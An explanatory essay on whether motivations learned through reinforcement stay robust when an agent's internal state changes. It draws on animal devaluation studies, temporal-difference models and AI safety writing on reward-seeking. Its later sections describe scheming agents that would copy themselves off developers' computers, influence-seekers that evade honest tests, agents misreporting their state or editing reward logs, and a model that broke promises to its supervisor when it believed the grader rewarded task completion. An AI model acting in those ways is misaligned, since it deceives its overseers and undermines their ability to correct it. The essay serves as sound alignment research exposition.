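# Whether learned motivations in AI agents remain robust to changes in internal state

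## What it means for a learned motivation to follow a need

A learned motivation is a tendency, acquired through experience, to seek or avoid some outcome. Rats, for example, learn to press levers that deliver sugar. Artificial agents acquire comparable tendencies through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a score and shifts towards whatever scored well. The agent always learns in some internal state, such as hunger or a full battery, and that state can later change. Psychologists have spent decades testing how animals behave after such a change. AI researchers have begun to run similar tests on artificial agents, including language models, the programs behind chatbots.

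*Internal state* means any variable inside the agent that can change while the world outside stays the same. Examples include the salt level in an animal's blood, the charge in a robot's battery, and a language model's beliefs or the patterns of activation among its artificial neurons. A *need* is what the agent requires, given its internal state, to stay within workable limits or to serve its intended purpose. The definition includes purpose because language models have no body to keep going.

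Behaviour can follow a need without learning. Around 1950 the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built small wheeled robots, his "tortoises", each with a light sensor and two vacuum-tube amplifiers. *Grey Walter Tortoise, Elsie*, a museum-style note on one of them, describes how the machines moved around near a lighted recharging hutch until the battery ran low, and then went in. Walter attributed this to the weak battery lowering the amplifiers' gain, so that bright light no longer made the tortoise turn away. He had built this response into the circuit, whereas a learning agent has to acquire it from experience, which may never have included a low battery.

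Suppose a delivery robot was trained by reinforcement learning. It earned a point for every parcel it delivered and lost a point each time it docked at its charger, so that it would not loiter there. The robot can read its battery gauge, but the gauge always showed 100% during training because technicians kept the battery full. Now the robot is at work, its battery is at 5% for the first time, and the charger is a few metres away. Will the robot dock, even though it has never earned a point for charging?

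### Reward, value and policy

At each step, a reinforcement learner in some state takes an action, receives a number called the *reward*, and enters a new state. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions. *Value* is its estimate of how much reward will follow in the long run. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, stresses that an effective agent chooses by value and not by immediate reward alone. A corridor that gives no reward can still have high value if it leads to a parcel.

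Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, write the value of a state s under a policy π as

V(s) = E[ R(s₁) + γR(s₂) + γ²R(s₃) + … ]

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow, R is the reward in each, and E denotes an average over chance. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less: with γ at 0.9, a reward on the third step counts for 0.81 of its face value. A second quantity, Q(s, a), is the same sum for an agent that starts by taking action a.

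The formula does not specify where R comes from. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) point out in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* that, in standard practice, the designer decides it in advance. Textbooks also tend to define the agent narrowly, so that a robot's own battery counts as part of its environment. The charge level can then be part of the state s, provided the designer includes it as an input.

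Agents estimate value in two broad ways. A *model-free* learner works directly from the rewards it receives. The best-known method, Q-learning, adjusts a stored number after every action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The bracket holds the difference between the agent's stored value and its new estimate, which is the reward r it just received plus the discounted value of the best action available in the new state s′. The learning rate η sets how far the stored value moves toward that estimate. If the robot's stored value for docking starts at zero, η is 0.1, and we ignore later rewards, one docking takes the value to −0.1, a second to −0.19, and twenty to about −0.88, approaching −1.

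Such a stored number is a *cached value*. It records the result of past experience but not the circumstances, so −0.88 doesn't show that the battery was full every time. If the robot's state includes the gauge reading, a plain table has no learned value for docking at 5%, and a neural network will extrapolate from what it learned at 100%. Neither method takes into account that a robot with an empty battery needs its charger.

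A *model-based* learner first estimates how actions change the world and what reward follows, then plans with those estimates (*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). This takes more memory, and more computation at the moment of choice, but it makes the agent more flexible. According to Carvalho and colleagues, when a route closes or an outcome loses its worth, a model usually needs only a local correction, whereas an agent that relies on cached values must relearn many of them, because each depends on everything downstream of it.

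An agent that plans, rather than relying on cached values, can still fail to follow a need, because its model includes a learned estimate of reward. The robot's estimate came entirely from days when docking was a waste of time. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the general point that if the learned reward estimate is biased, a better model of the world can make matters worse, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal. Planning might send the robot to the charger if its model includes the fact that a flat battery means no more deliveries, but it would not without that link.

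### Three things the robot could be pursuing

During training, a robot that stayed away from the charger could have been following a need, the reward signal or a correlated feature. Its battery was full, so it didn't need to dock. Docking lost the robot a point, so avoiding the charger kept its reward higher. The charger's shape and blinking light were correlated with losing points, so a robot that only avoided objects with those features would also have done well. At 5% battery, the robot needs to dock, but docking still loses it a point and the charger looks the same, so the three can now lead to different behaviour.

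Saying that an agent "pursues" one of these is a claim about its behaviour across situations. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* defines a motivation as a pattern of computation that favours actions it "believes" will lead to some result X. The definition is meant for predicting what the AI will do, and does not assume that the AI contains a distinct part corresponding to a belief or a motivation. In this sense, a robot can be motivated to reach a charger without having feelings about it. It can also have several motivations at once, each active in different circumstances.

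Training acts on conduct, so it cannot separate motivations that produce the same conduct. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes this more precise by defining a *proxy goal* as one that calls for much the same behaviour as the true goal in most training situations but radically different behaviour in some new ones. If the situations that distinguish the two goals are rare in training, an agent with the wrong goal scores almost as well as possible, and training does little to correct it. For the robot, the distinguishing situation never occurred in training. An agent that keeps its skills but pursues such a proxy exhibits *goal misgeneralisation*. In an example from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a game-playing agent heads for the place where the coin was during training.

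The same problem arises with language models, where the signal comes from a *grader*, which is a program, a person or another model that scores the answers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a model that aims at the grader's approval and a model that aims at what its developers intended behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains that the difference still matters because models that behave very similarly in training can behave radically differently in use, depending on what motivated them.

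Which of the three an agent learns to pursue probably depends on how consistently each correlates with reward and how easily the agent can represent it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* gives the rule of thumb that, other things equal, agents tend to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward. This would seem to favour the signal, which correlates perfectly with itself. The need correlates with the signal only as well as the designers arranged, because in standard reinforcement learning it affects training only through their choice of reward. But other things are seldom equal. An agent can aim at the signal only if it represents the signal somehow, and a delivery robot may not represent the score at all, while a charger's blinking light is easy to detect.

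### Two senses of "robust"

Some motivations should change with internal state, and in these cases a motivation is robust if it changes when the need does. An animal should seek salt only when it is short of it. The robot should head for its charger when its battery is at 5% but not when it is at 100%.

Other motivations should remain the same when internal state changes. A bookkeeper should report the same total whether tired or rested, and a language model should be honest whatever it believes about how someone will score it. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research tested this kind of honesty on a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from a run without safety training. They trained copies of the checkpoint on invented documents that described what the grader rewards. When the documents said the grader rewarded completed tasks, the model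 broke an explicit promise to its supervisor 87% of the time to finish a coding task. When they said it rewarded honesty, the model broke the promise 9% of the time. The task was the same in both conditions, but the model's belief about what the grader rewards differed.

Both senses count here, and the test for both is whether the agent's behaviour still serves the need after the internal change. A robot's need for charge grows as its battery drains, but the need for truthful delivery records does not. If the robot drives to its charger at 5%, its motivation to charge is robust. If it also starts logging undelivered parcels as delivered to save itself the trip, its honesty has failed under the same internal change. Testing only one kind of need can mislead, because an agent whose behaviour never varied with its internal state would pass every honesty test but let its battery run flat.

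### The revaluation test

To find out what a learned motivation tracks, an experimenter can train an agent, change its internal state or the worth of an outcome, and watch what it does before it has a chance to learn anything new. This is a *revaluation test*. *Devaluation* is the common case in which the outcome loses its worth. The rat experiment in *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* shows the usual steps:

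1. Rats learn two actions, one of which earns grain pellets and the other sucrose pellets.
2. Away from the training cage, each rat gets free access to 15 grams of one of the two foods for an hour, until it has had its fill of that food in particular.
3. The rat goes straight back to the training cage for ten minutes. Both actions are available and neither produces any food.
4. The experimenters offer both foods freely, to check that the rat really has gone off the one it ate.
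5. They later repeat the test with the other food devalued.

If the rat has linked each action to its food, and each food to its current value, it should favour the action that produces the food it still wants. It should keep performing both actions as before if it relies on cached values, because neither action's cached value has changed.

The third step has to come without reward because reward would change what the rat has learned. If the pellets kept coming, a full rat would press, get a pellet it no longer wants, and the ordinary update rule would lower the stored value of pressing. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a pellet now worth nothing, a stored value of 1 falls to about 0.35 within ten presses. A purely model-free animal would soon press less, and an experimenter who averaged over ten minutes might conclude that it knew what the lever was for. Removing the pellets rules out that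 explanation. The rat still learns that pressing no longer produces pellets, but it learns the same about the other action, so a preference between them at the very start must come from what the rat brought to the test.

Fullness could also make an animal sluggish, so a good design compares two foods. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, the experimenters let mice drink a flavoured nutrition shake for 45 minutes before the test. On one day it was the flavour the mice had worked for, and on another day it was a different one. The mice drank similar amounts on both days, but those with limited training pressed the lever less after filling up on the flavour it used to deliver than after filling up on the other.

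Animals do not always adjust their behavior when an outcome loses value. In the experiments that Carvalho and colleagues review, moderately trained rats tend to press less for a devalued food, while extensively trained rats tend to keep pressing. An animal that does adjust is not necessarily planning. An agent could store predictions of which situations follow which, estimate reward separately, and combine the two when it chooses. Such an agent adapts immediately when the value of an outcome changes, but it makes mistakes when the route to the outcome changes.

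Carvalho and colleagues describe an experiment by Momennejad and colleagues (2017) that separates these possibilities. People first learned that one starting point led to $10 and another to $1. They then relearned only the later stages, with either the payoffs or the connecting routes swapped, and finally chose between the two starting points. A learner with only cached values should keep its old choice in both cases, while a planner should switch in both. People switched in both but did better when the payoffs had changed, which suggests a mixture of planning and cached prediction. A drained battery is more like a change in payoff than a change in route, because the charger stays in the same place and only the value of reaching it changes.

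*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, an essay on the neuroscience of motivation, gives reasons for even more caution. It is hard to infer an algorithm from the behaviour it produces, and the distinction between model-free and model-based learning comes from AI and may not match how brains are organised. The test therefore measures what an agent does more reliably than how it does it.

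The test for the robot is its first decision at 5% charge, before it receives any current or score. If it reaches the dock by accident and later returns, it may only have learned from the accident. The robot has never been low on charge, so its position is harder than that of the rats and mice above, which had been full many times and could have learned how fullness changes the appeal of food. Animal experiments on unfamiliar needs give mixed results. Rats that had learned while hungry to press a lever for sugar water did not favour that lever when thirsty unless they had already drunk sugar water while thirsty. But rats in their first salt shortage went eagerly to a cue for salt that they used to avoid.

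There are four views relevant to what the robot will do. One is that past reward leaves an agent with tendencies that stay the same until new experience changes them. A rival view is that agents trained on reward come to pursue reward itself, and so do whatever they expect to be rewarded for. A third, from research on animal motivation, is that the body's current need changes how strongly a learned cue attracts the animal from moment to moment, even when the animal has never felt that need before. The fourth, which Yoshida and colleagues defend, is about how to build the agent. They argue that its reward should be the reduction of a need, so that the same event gives more or less reward as the internal state changes.

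## The view that learned motivation is what past reward left behind

If learned motivation is only what past reward left behind, the delivery robot at 5% charge will do whatever earned it points at 100%. Reward leaves an agent with stored values and habits during learning, and a later change in need can alter these only by giving the agent new experiences to learn from. The main argument for this view is that the robot can't have stored what charging is worth on an empty battery, because nothing in its training showed it.

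### How reward becomes a stored value

The standard account of how agents store values is *temporal-difference learning*, the family of methods that includes Q-learning. A simpler version keeps one value for each situation instead of one for each action in it. Its *prediction error*, δ, plays the part of the bracket in the Q-learning rule:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the situation the agent has just left and s′ is the one it is now in. As before, the learning rate η sets how much of the error goes into the stored value:

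V(s) ← V(s) + ηδ

Suppose the robot travels from a lobby into a corridor and then to a desk, where a delivery earns 1 point. All values start at zero, η is 0.3 and γ is 0.9. On the first run, leaving the lobby produces no error, because the corridor's value is still zero. Leaving the corridor produces an error of 1, so the corridor's value rises to 0.3. On the second run, the lobby's error is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so its value rises to 0.081, and the corridor's value rises to 0.51. After many runs, the corridor's value is nearly 1 and the lobby's is nearly 0.9, although the robot has never earned a point for entering either.

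Value therefore moves backwards from a reward to whatever reliably comes before it, which is how a place or a sound can become attractive. This backward movement also makes revaluation slow. If deliveries were no longer rewarded, the corridor would have to lose value before the lobby could.

### A cue's pull as its stored value

Many recordings from animals suggest that dopamine neurons fire in proportion to δ. McClure, Daw and Montague (2003) used this finding to explain motivation as well as learning in *A computational substrate for incentive salience*. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson had argued that dopamine gives a cue *incentive salience*, the pull that makes an animal approach the cue and work for the reward it signals. McClure and colleagues proposed that incentive salience is expected future reward, the V that temporal-difference learning estimates.

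They tested the idea against an experiment by Ikemoto and Panksepp, in which rats ran along a one-armed maze to drink sugar solution. Drugs that reduced dopamine signalling made the rats run much more slowly. When the experimenters moved the rats to the bottle, however, they drank normal amounts. In the model, a virtual rat considers a move, works out the prediction error that the move would bring, and accepts it with probability

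P = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(δ − b)))

where m is a scaling constant and b is the strength of the drug. With m at 1 and δ at 0.5, raising b from 0 to 1 lowers the chance of accepting the move from 0.62 to 0.38. The virtual rat hesitates longer at each position and so runs more slowly, as the real ones did.

The model fits the results for low doses even better. Wise and colleagues gave rats small amounts of a dopamine-blocking drug, pimozide, and found no slowing at first. On a second day of testing, a week later, the rats slowed from run to run, much like rats that no longer found food at the end of the maze. Temporal-difference learning predicts this. The food arrives as expected, so the prediction error should be zero, but the drug subtracts b and makes it negative. Each run then lowers the stored value of the goal and, later, of the positions leading to it.

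This is good evidence that some motivation fades only with experience. But the drug term represents hunger or a low battery poorly. It lowers δ by the same amount for every move, so it can make a rat sluggish but cannot make it favor the one move that leads to what its body lacks. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, object that when a reward's value suddenly changes, how strongly a cue attracts the animal in this model can change only after the animal encounters the reward again. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, confirmed this in a simulation of the salt experiment. Their temporal-difference learner kept avoiding the salt cue when short of salt, whereas the real rats approached it.

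### What animals carry over from training

The salt result shows that animal motivation involves more than stored value, but stored value does seem to guide choice in other experiments. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020) describes a study by Aw and colleagues in which animals learned to get food by one action when hungry and by another when nearly full. They later preferred the action they had learned while hungry, whether or not they were hungry during the test. Food is presumably worth more to a hungry animal, and the action seems to have kept that higher value. But because both actions led to food, the animals' current need gave them no reason to prefer either. The study therefore shows that stored value can decide between actions that meet the same need, but not that it can override a need.

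Cues one step removed from a reward provide stronger evidence. Suppose an animal learns that a light comes before food, and then that a tone comes before the light. Dayan and Berridge (2014) report in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* that making the food worthless immediately weakens the response to a cue like the light but has less effect on the response to a cue like the tone. This would be expected if value had transferred to the tone and no longer depended on any thought of food.

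Habits may form in the same way. In an example from *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, someone who has often walked to a shelf for candy may walk there again without thinking of candy, because the walk itself has acquired value. *On the origin of the reward function* (2025) argues that an acquired value can even enter the reward function an animal uses to make decisions, so that the animal will work for a cue that was once neutral.

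A cached value is not the only possible explanation for persistence after devaluation. Dayan and Berridge suggest that long training may make an animal's idea of the outcome less specific. A cue that once brought to mind fresh watermelon might come to suggest only something juicy and pleasant. If watermelon later makes the animal ill, the animal still expects something pleasant and keeps responding until it tastes the fruit again.

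The two explanations differ in what else should change behaviour. Dayan and Berridge imagine someone who feels hungry at the smell of street food and then reads in a newspaper that street food in London is unhygienic. This news could make the smell less tempting in London if the smell evokes a blurred expectation of food, but not if it evokes only a cached value, which includes no information about what the smell predicts. Experiments that only count lever presses after devaluation do not distinguish the two explanations, so they probably overstate how much of an animal's behaviour depends on cached values.

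### Why the robot may never find out

Suppose the robot's stored value for docking has settled at −1, whatever the battery gauge reads. Its operators now change the scoring so that docking on a low battery earns a point. If the learning rate is 0.3 and we ignore later rewards, the stored value changes as follows:

| Dockings under the new scoring | Calculation | Stored value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | −1 |
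| 1 | −1 + 0.3 × (1 − (−1)) | −0.4 |
| 2 | −0.4 + 0.3 × (1 − (−0.4)) | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.02 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.02) | 0.31 |

If driving past the charger is worth 0, the robot will prefer docking only after it has docked twice. But a robot that always takes the action with the highest stored value will never dock, so its estimate for docking stays at −1.

To avoid this trap, designers usually make learning agents act at random some of the time. If the robot makes one decision in twenty at random, choosing among four actions, it will dock on one in eighty of its chances to do so and will need 160 chances, on average, to dock twice. At 5% charge it probably won't get that many. The operators may also have switched off random exploration, or learning altogether, before putting the robot to work.

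Mistaken aversions are harder to correct than mistaken attractions. If the robot overvalued a corridor, it would go there, earn less than it expected and lower its estimate. When it undervalues the charger, it stays away and doesn't learn that its estimate is too low. Stored values are therefore least reliable when an agent comes to need something it has learned to avoid.

### Planning with a remembered reward

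A planner can foresee the result of docking without docking, but it can still misjudge what that result is worth if it relies on a learned estimate of reward. Steven Byrnes, in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), distinguishes planners that learn about their reward function only by observing past rewards from planners that don't have this problem. Byrnes groups the first kind with all model-free learners. These agents have no way to know that an outcome they have always found bad would now be good.

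Two game-playing programs from DeepMind, AlphaZero and MuZero, illustrate the difference. Both look ahead before choosing a move. AlphaZero can apply the true reward function to any position in its search, including one that has never come up before. In chess, for example, it can use the rules to determine whether a position is checkmate and who has won. MuZero has to predict rewards using a model fitted to rewards it received in the past.

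A robot built like MuZero could correctly predict that it would reach the charger with 5% of its battery left, but its reward model would still predict a negative reward for docking. The designers could make the robot uncertain when the gauge reading is unfamiliar, and it might then dock as an experiment. But it would have no more reason to try the charger than to try anything else it had never done at 5%.

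A robot built like AlphaZero could make the right choice the first time. Suppose the operators' new formula awards +1 for docking below 20% charge and −1 otherwise. The robot could apply this formula to an imagined docking at 5%, get +1, and drive to the charger. This works only because the formula depends on the battery's charge. Under the original scoring, which took off a point for every docking, the true reward function would return −1, and the robot's only reason to go to the charger would be the prospect of lost deliveries.

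The agent must also be able to consult the reward function. If a technician awards the points by pressing a button, the robot has no formula to run and can only guess what the technician would do. Byrnes doubts that brains can consult their true reward function either, since it depends on hormones, thousands of pain receptors and several brain regions. He has since replaced the essay, citing many mistakes and confusions, but the distinction between the two kinds of planner does not depend on the essay's account of the brain.

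### Successor representations

Between caching and planning lies the *successor representation*, the technical name for storing predictions of which situations follow which and estimating reward separately. Carvalho and colleagues write the value of a state as

V(s) = Σ M(s, s̃) R(s̃)

where M(s, s̃) is the number of future visits to state s̃ that the agent expects when starting from s, with later visits counting for less, and R(s̃) is the reward there. The sum runs over all states. The agent can learn M by temporal-difference learning, with visits taking the place of rewards.

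Suppose the charger is two steps from a junction, and the robot learned M while regularly following that route to the charger. With a discount factor of 0.9, a single visit on the second step gives M a value of 0.9. If the reward for docking is −1, the charger contributes −0.9 to the junction's value. When the robot changes the −1 in R to +1, the contribution becomes +0.9, even if the robot has not docked since.

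But the robot must first learn that R has changed. In *Temporally Extended Successor Representations*, Sargent, Barry and colleagues (2022) trained agents in simulated grids with two possible goal sites. The reward stayed at one site for 10,000 episodes, then moved to the other for another 10,000. Agents with successor representations changed their policies sharply over a short run of episodes, while model-free agents kept returning to the old site and took much longer to adapt.

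Both still had difficulty finding the new reward. In the hardest grid, the ordinary successor agent did not, on average, find the best policy within 10,000 episodes. The most successful agent combined a successor representation with the ability to repeat an action up to seven times, which took it further from its usual route. It adapted about 3.5 times faster than the next fastest agent. A successor representation therefore speeds up adjustment to a new reward only after the agent has found that reward or received it from someone else.

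M also depends on the policy the robot was following when it learned. Carvalho and colleagues list this as a limitation, and it matters most for places the agent avoids. If the robot is right beside the charger, the action "dock" leads there with certainty, so the new reward counts in full. If it is one step further away, M reflects the old policy, under which the robot would turn aside at the next step. The expected number of visits to the charger is then close to zero, so the new reward adds almost nothing to the value of moving towards it.

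Successor representations also take up a lot of memory. In a simulated room of 36 squares, the successor agent that Millidge and colleagues built had to store 1,296 numbers, one for each ordered pair of squares.

Cached values, learned reward models and successor representations differ greatly in how fast they can use new information about reward, but none of them can produce that information. To value charging correctly at 5% battery, an agent must have relevant experience, generalise correctly from other experience, or be given the answer by its designers. Evolution could have given animals some of the answers, which is one reason the salt-starved rats are not a counterexample to this argument.

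### What reward reinforces in a neural network

The same idea appears in AI safety as a claim about what training does to neural networks. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that a capable agent trained on reward will not necessarily want reward, contrary to a common assumption. The essay deals with *policy-gradient* methods, which directly adjust a network to make actions that led to high reward more likely. Turner writes that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", meaning that it shapes the computations that determine what the agent does next. Those computations need not include any representation of reward.

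Turner's main example is an AI that picks up trash. A person presses a button to reinforce it whenever it puts trash in a can. At those moments, its network is presumably processing trash, cans and arm movements, so training strengthens the computations that connect them. Suppose the AI later works out that the button causes these updates. Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, since training has never reinforced decisions it made in order to get the button pressed. An AI that cares about putting trash away would even have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the AI to press buttons instead of putting trash away.

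Turner defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. The trash AI would not meet this definition, however much reward it had collected in training. The definition makes the claim testable in principle, but a test would have to separate reward from task completion, which ordinary training rarely does.

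On this account, what past reward leaves behind can be more flexible than a cached value. The agent might plan ahead to get trash into cans in unfamiliar rooms. Its tendencies can also depend on its internal state. For example, Turner imagines reward reinforcing a person's thought to raise a slice of pizza to the mouth if it is there and "I'm hungry". But training can teach an agent to act differently when hungry only if hunger varied during training, as the delivery robot's charge did not, or if the agent generalises from something similar.

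Textbook theorems prove that certain learning methods converge on the policy that earns the most reward, which seems to contradict Turner's view. Turner answers that these guarantees require far more exploration than any real agent could survive. If they applied to people, a sufficiently rewarding drug on the other side of the world would eventually draw everyone to it. The guarantees also fail for the robot that never docks, which misses a reward only a few metres away.

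Another objection is that training selects agents for getting reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, yet they do not generally aim at that. Selection alone therefore doesn't determine what an agent wants. Turner's reply leaves open which of the possible goals training will favour, a causal question that defenders of reward-seeking address directly.

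Turner has since narrowed the argument. Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but in November 2022 corrected this as untrue in general and replaced it with the claim that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. A later note restricts the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which excludes planners like AlphaZero that search explicitly for outcomes that score well. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection by the pseudonymous writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Turner's argument is about the policy, and a learning algorithm can be designed to increase reward while the policy it produces aims at something else.

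### Broad training and general aims

The main reply to Turner, which Turner's essay itself states in answer to a question about learning algorithms, is that broad training favours general aims over narrow habits. If an agent trains on a thousand tasks, including solving mazes and writing sonnets, only the mazes reinforce a trick for solving mazes, while every task could reinforce a tendency to work out what will score well and then do it. Over a long training run, that general tendency might grow much stronger than any task-specific trick.

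The reply is strongest for language models, which train on many kinds of tasks and have already learned the concept of reward from their pretraining text. Turner acknowledges in the essay that starting from a pretrained language model makes a difference, but does not analyse that case.

Turner responds that broad training selects just as strongly for agents that do the rewarded activities, and that wanting reward is only one of the motivations that would lead an agent to do them. This seems right, since following instructions and finishing whatever one has started are also general aims that could help with both mazes and sonnets. But if broad training does produce general aims, then a picture of learned motivation as a collection of separate habits fits narrowly trained agents much better than broadly trained ones.

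Suppose the operators had trained the robot in a hundred buildings, with its battery at every level. Avoiding one charger's blinking light would have been of little use in the other buildings. Keeping its battery usable would have served it well in all of them, and so would aiming to collect as many points as possible. Whenever more deliveries lay ahead, either aim would have sent it to the charger at 5%, even if it lost a point by docking. The aims would lead to different behavior after the last delivery of a shift, when docking still loses a point but the robot can no longer earn any back. A robot that aimed to keep its battery usable would dock, while one that aimed to collect points would stay where it was. If every training run had stopped before the end of a shift, the operators could not tell from the robot's record which aim it had learned.

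## The view that agents trained on reward come to pursue reward

The training record could not show whether the robot had learned to keep its battery usable or to collect points. Some AI safety researchers expect capable agents to end up pursuing the points, or something close to them. Alex Mallen of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research explained the reasoning in December 2025 in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, building on a diagram by Buck Shlegeris. Training strengthens whatever produced high-scoring behaviour, so an agent should end up with motivations that produce such behaviour.

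### How a motivation gains influence

In the behavioural selection model, an agent's decisions result from many *cognitive patterns*, computations that affect what the agent does. A pattern has influence to the extent that the agent would act differently without it. Researchers could estimate this by disabling the pattern and measuring how the probability of each action changes. A motivation's *fitness* is the extent to which the behaviour it produces in training causes it to have influence once the agent is deployed.

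Mallen's example is a coding agent. Its reward on each task is the number of test cases its program passes plus a score from a reward model, a second AI that grades the program. The causes and effects run like this:

the agent's code → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in use → whatever that influence brings about

The step from reward to influence works because reinforcement learning makes high-reward actions more likely, which strengthens the patterns that favoured those actions.

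One can judge a motivation's fitness by finding its target on this chain and asking whether an agent pursuing that target would also increase its influence. An agent that wants reward clearly would. An agent that wants to maximize the number of paperclips decades from now would too, if it understands that it must first do well in training.

Some cases depend on what the agent can do. Suppose it wants a high number in the log file that records its rewards. If it can raise that number only by passing tests, it also earns real reward. If it learns to edit the log without affecting the reward that training uses, the edits don't increase its fitness.

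### Motivations that earn the most reward

If a task has ten tests worth a point each, and two of them mistakenly accept only a wrong answer, an agent must satisfy those two as well to get all ten points. Mallen describes three kinds of motivation that would lead a capable agent to do this.

*Fitness-seekers* want to be selected, or want something that leads almost directly to selection. Reward-seekers are the best-known example. In the coding agent's chain, reward is the only route to influence, so an agent that maximizes reward also maximizes its fitness.

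*Schemers* want something that influence would bring, such as long-term power, and earn reward as a means to it. They can lose fitness when they find what looks like a better means. A schemer might give up some reward for a chance to copy itself off its developer's computers, or mistake a trap for a real opportunity and get caught.

Mallen uses the term *kludges* for mixtures of narrower drives that together earn the most reward. One drive might be to pass any test the agent encounters, and another to write what the reward model scores highly. Each drive has to correlate with reward only in the situations where it is active, so a kludge can include rules and rote habits. This is close to Turner's view that reward builds separate tendencies into an agent, but Mallen adds the condition that the tendencies together earn the most reward.

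Mallen doubts that a kludge of motivations would be very piecemeal, because an agent facing a new kind of task has no suitable habit, and only a general motivation earns the reward. Broad training may favour general aims for much the same reason. Mallen's argument is weaker if developers use only a few kinds of reward, since one drive for each kind would then be enough.

When several motivations all earn the top score, fitness alone doesn't determine which one an agent learns. Mallen calls the other considerations *implicit priors*. A single goal may take up less of a network than many separate drives, which favours reward-seekers and schemers over kludges. A reward-seeker can also skip the reasoning that connects a long-term aim to the current score, and a long-term aim that never changes what the agent does in training might disappear. On the other hand, there are far more possible long-term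 aims than versions of reward-seeking, which could make schemers more likely. One reader objected that counting possible aims proves nothing without an account of which aims neural networks tend to learn.

### Why the intended motivation scores lower

Developers of a coding agent want correct programs, but they reward the agent for passing tests. If two of a task's ten tests are faulty and reject correct programs, an agent that wants to write correct programs passes eight, while a reward-seeker passes all ten. Training therefore favours the reward-seeker on any task with faulty tests. If every test were sound, both agents would pass all ten and earn the same reward, so training would favour neither.

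The robot's reward has a similar flaw. Its operators want it to keep a usable battery, but they deduct a point whenever it docks. A robot that recharges at the end of each shift therefore scores one point less per shift than a robot that stays out.

Developers can reduce the disadvantage by correcting the reward. They can also change the instructions, a method known as *inoculation prompting*. If they tell the coding agent during training to pass every test, including faulty ones, an agent that simply follows instructions also scores ten. Even without these changes, an agent might combine the intended motivation with a small habit of satisfying faulty tests. A lower score therefore counts against the intended motivation but does not rule it out.

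### From reward-seeking to fitness-seeking

Companies also examine a trained model before they release it, so its influence depends on more than reward. In January 2026, Mallen therefore widened the category in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* to include *influence-seekers*, which want to be the AI that people end up using and will give up reward to achieve that. The arguments for expecting reward-seekers apply just as well to influence-seekers.

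An *honest test* would distinguish reward-seekers from influence-seekers. Suppose developers offer the coding agent the maximum reward for sabotaging a program inside a sealed-off computer, and the agent knows they will try to train this tendency out of any agent that accepts. A reward-seeker accepts because it cares only about its current reward. An influence-seeker refuses because it could lose its place by accepting. If the developers then discard every agent that accepts, they may be left with influence-seekers, which are harder to detect. The test also requires the agent to trust the developers, since a reward-seeker that expects them to withhold the reward has no reason to accept.

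*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* distinguishes reward-seeking agents that want reward only in the current training episode from those that also want it beyond that episode, for example for every copy of the same model. Suppose each of the robot's shifts is one episode. After the last delivery, a robot that cares only about this shift's points has no reason to dock, but one that also cares about tomorrow's points does, because it will need charge to earn them. Docking at the end of a shift is therefore weaker evidence that the robot wants a usable battery than it first appears.

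### What each kind would do at 5% charge

Suppose the robot has finished its last delivery, its battery is at 5%, and it is capable enough to represent its score and to plan. The table shows the behaviour to expect from each motivation.

| What the robot pursues | Docking still loses a point | Operators announce that docking now earns a point |
|---|---|---|
| Points in this shift | Stays away | Docks if it believes them |
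| Staying in service | Docks if operators would replace a robot with a flat battery | Docks |
| A long-term aim of its own | Docks if it will need the charge, unless the lost point puts its place at risk | Docks |
| Narrow habits, including avoiding the charger | Stays away | Stays away until new experience changes the habit |
| A usable battery | Docks | Docks |

A low battery matters to a reward-seeker only through its effect on points. If it had ten deliveries left, docking would earn it 10 − 1 = 9 points, while letting its battery go flat would earn it none. It would recharge only as long as the scoring made that worthwhile. If the operators scored its reported charge instead of its actual charge, it would have a reason to misreport it.

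A change of belief, however, can redirect a reward-seeker immediately. In the earlier example, a robot with a stored value of −1 had to dock twice under the new scoring before it preferred docking, whereas a reward-seeker only has to believe the announcement. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that developers might redirect such agents by truthfully describing the new reward, without further training. This would stop working if the agent kept learning while in use and found that it never received the promised points.

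An agent's belief about whether it is still in training is also an internal state. Some reward-seekers might always act as though they were in training, whatever the evidence. Others might give reward less weight as they become more confident that training is over. Suppose the robot loses a point for docking, but a weaker drive to keep its battery usable makes docking worth 0.3. If the robot thinks there is a 90% chance that it is still in training, docking is worth −0.9 + 0.3 = −0.6, and it stays away. At 10%, docking is worth −0.1 + 0.3 = 0.2, and it docks. For a robot that always assumes it is in training, docking is always worth −1 + 0.3 = −0.7, so it stays away regardless of the evidence.

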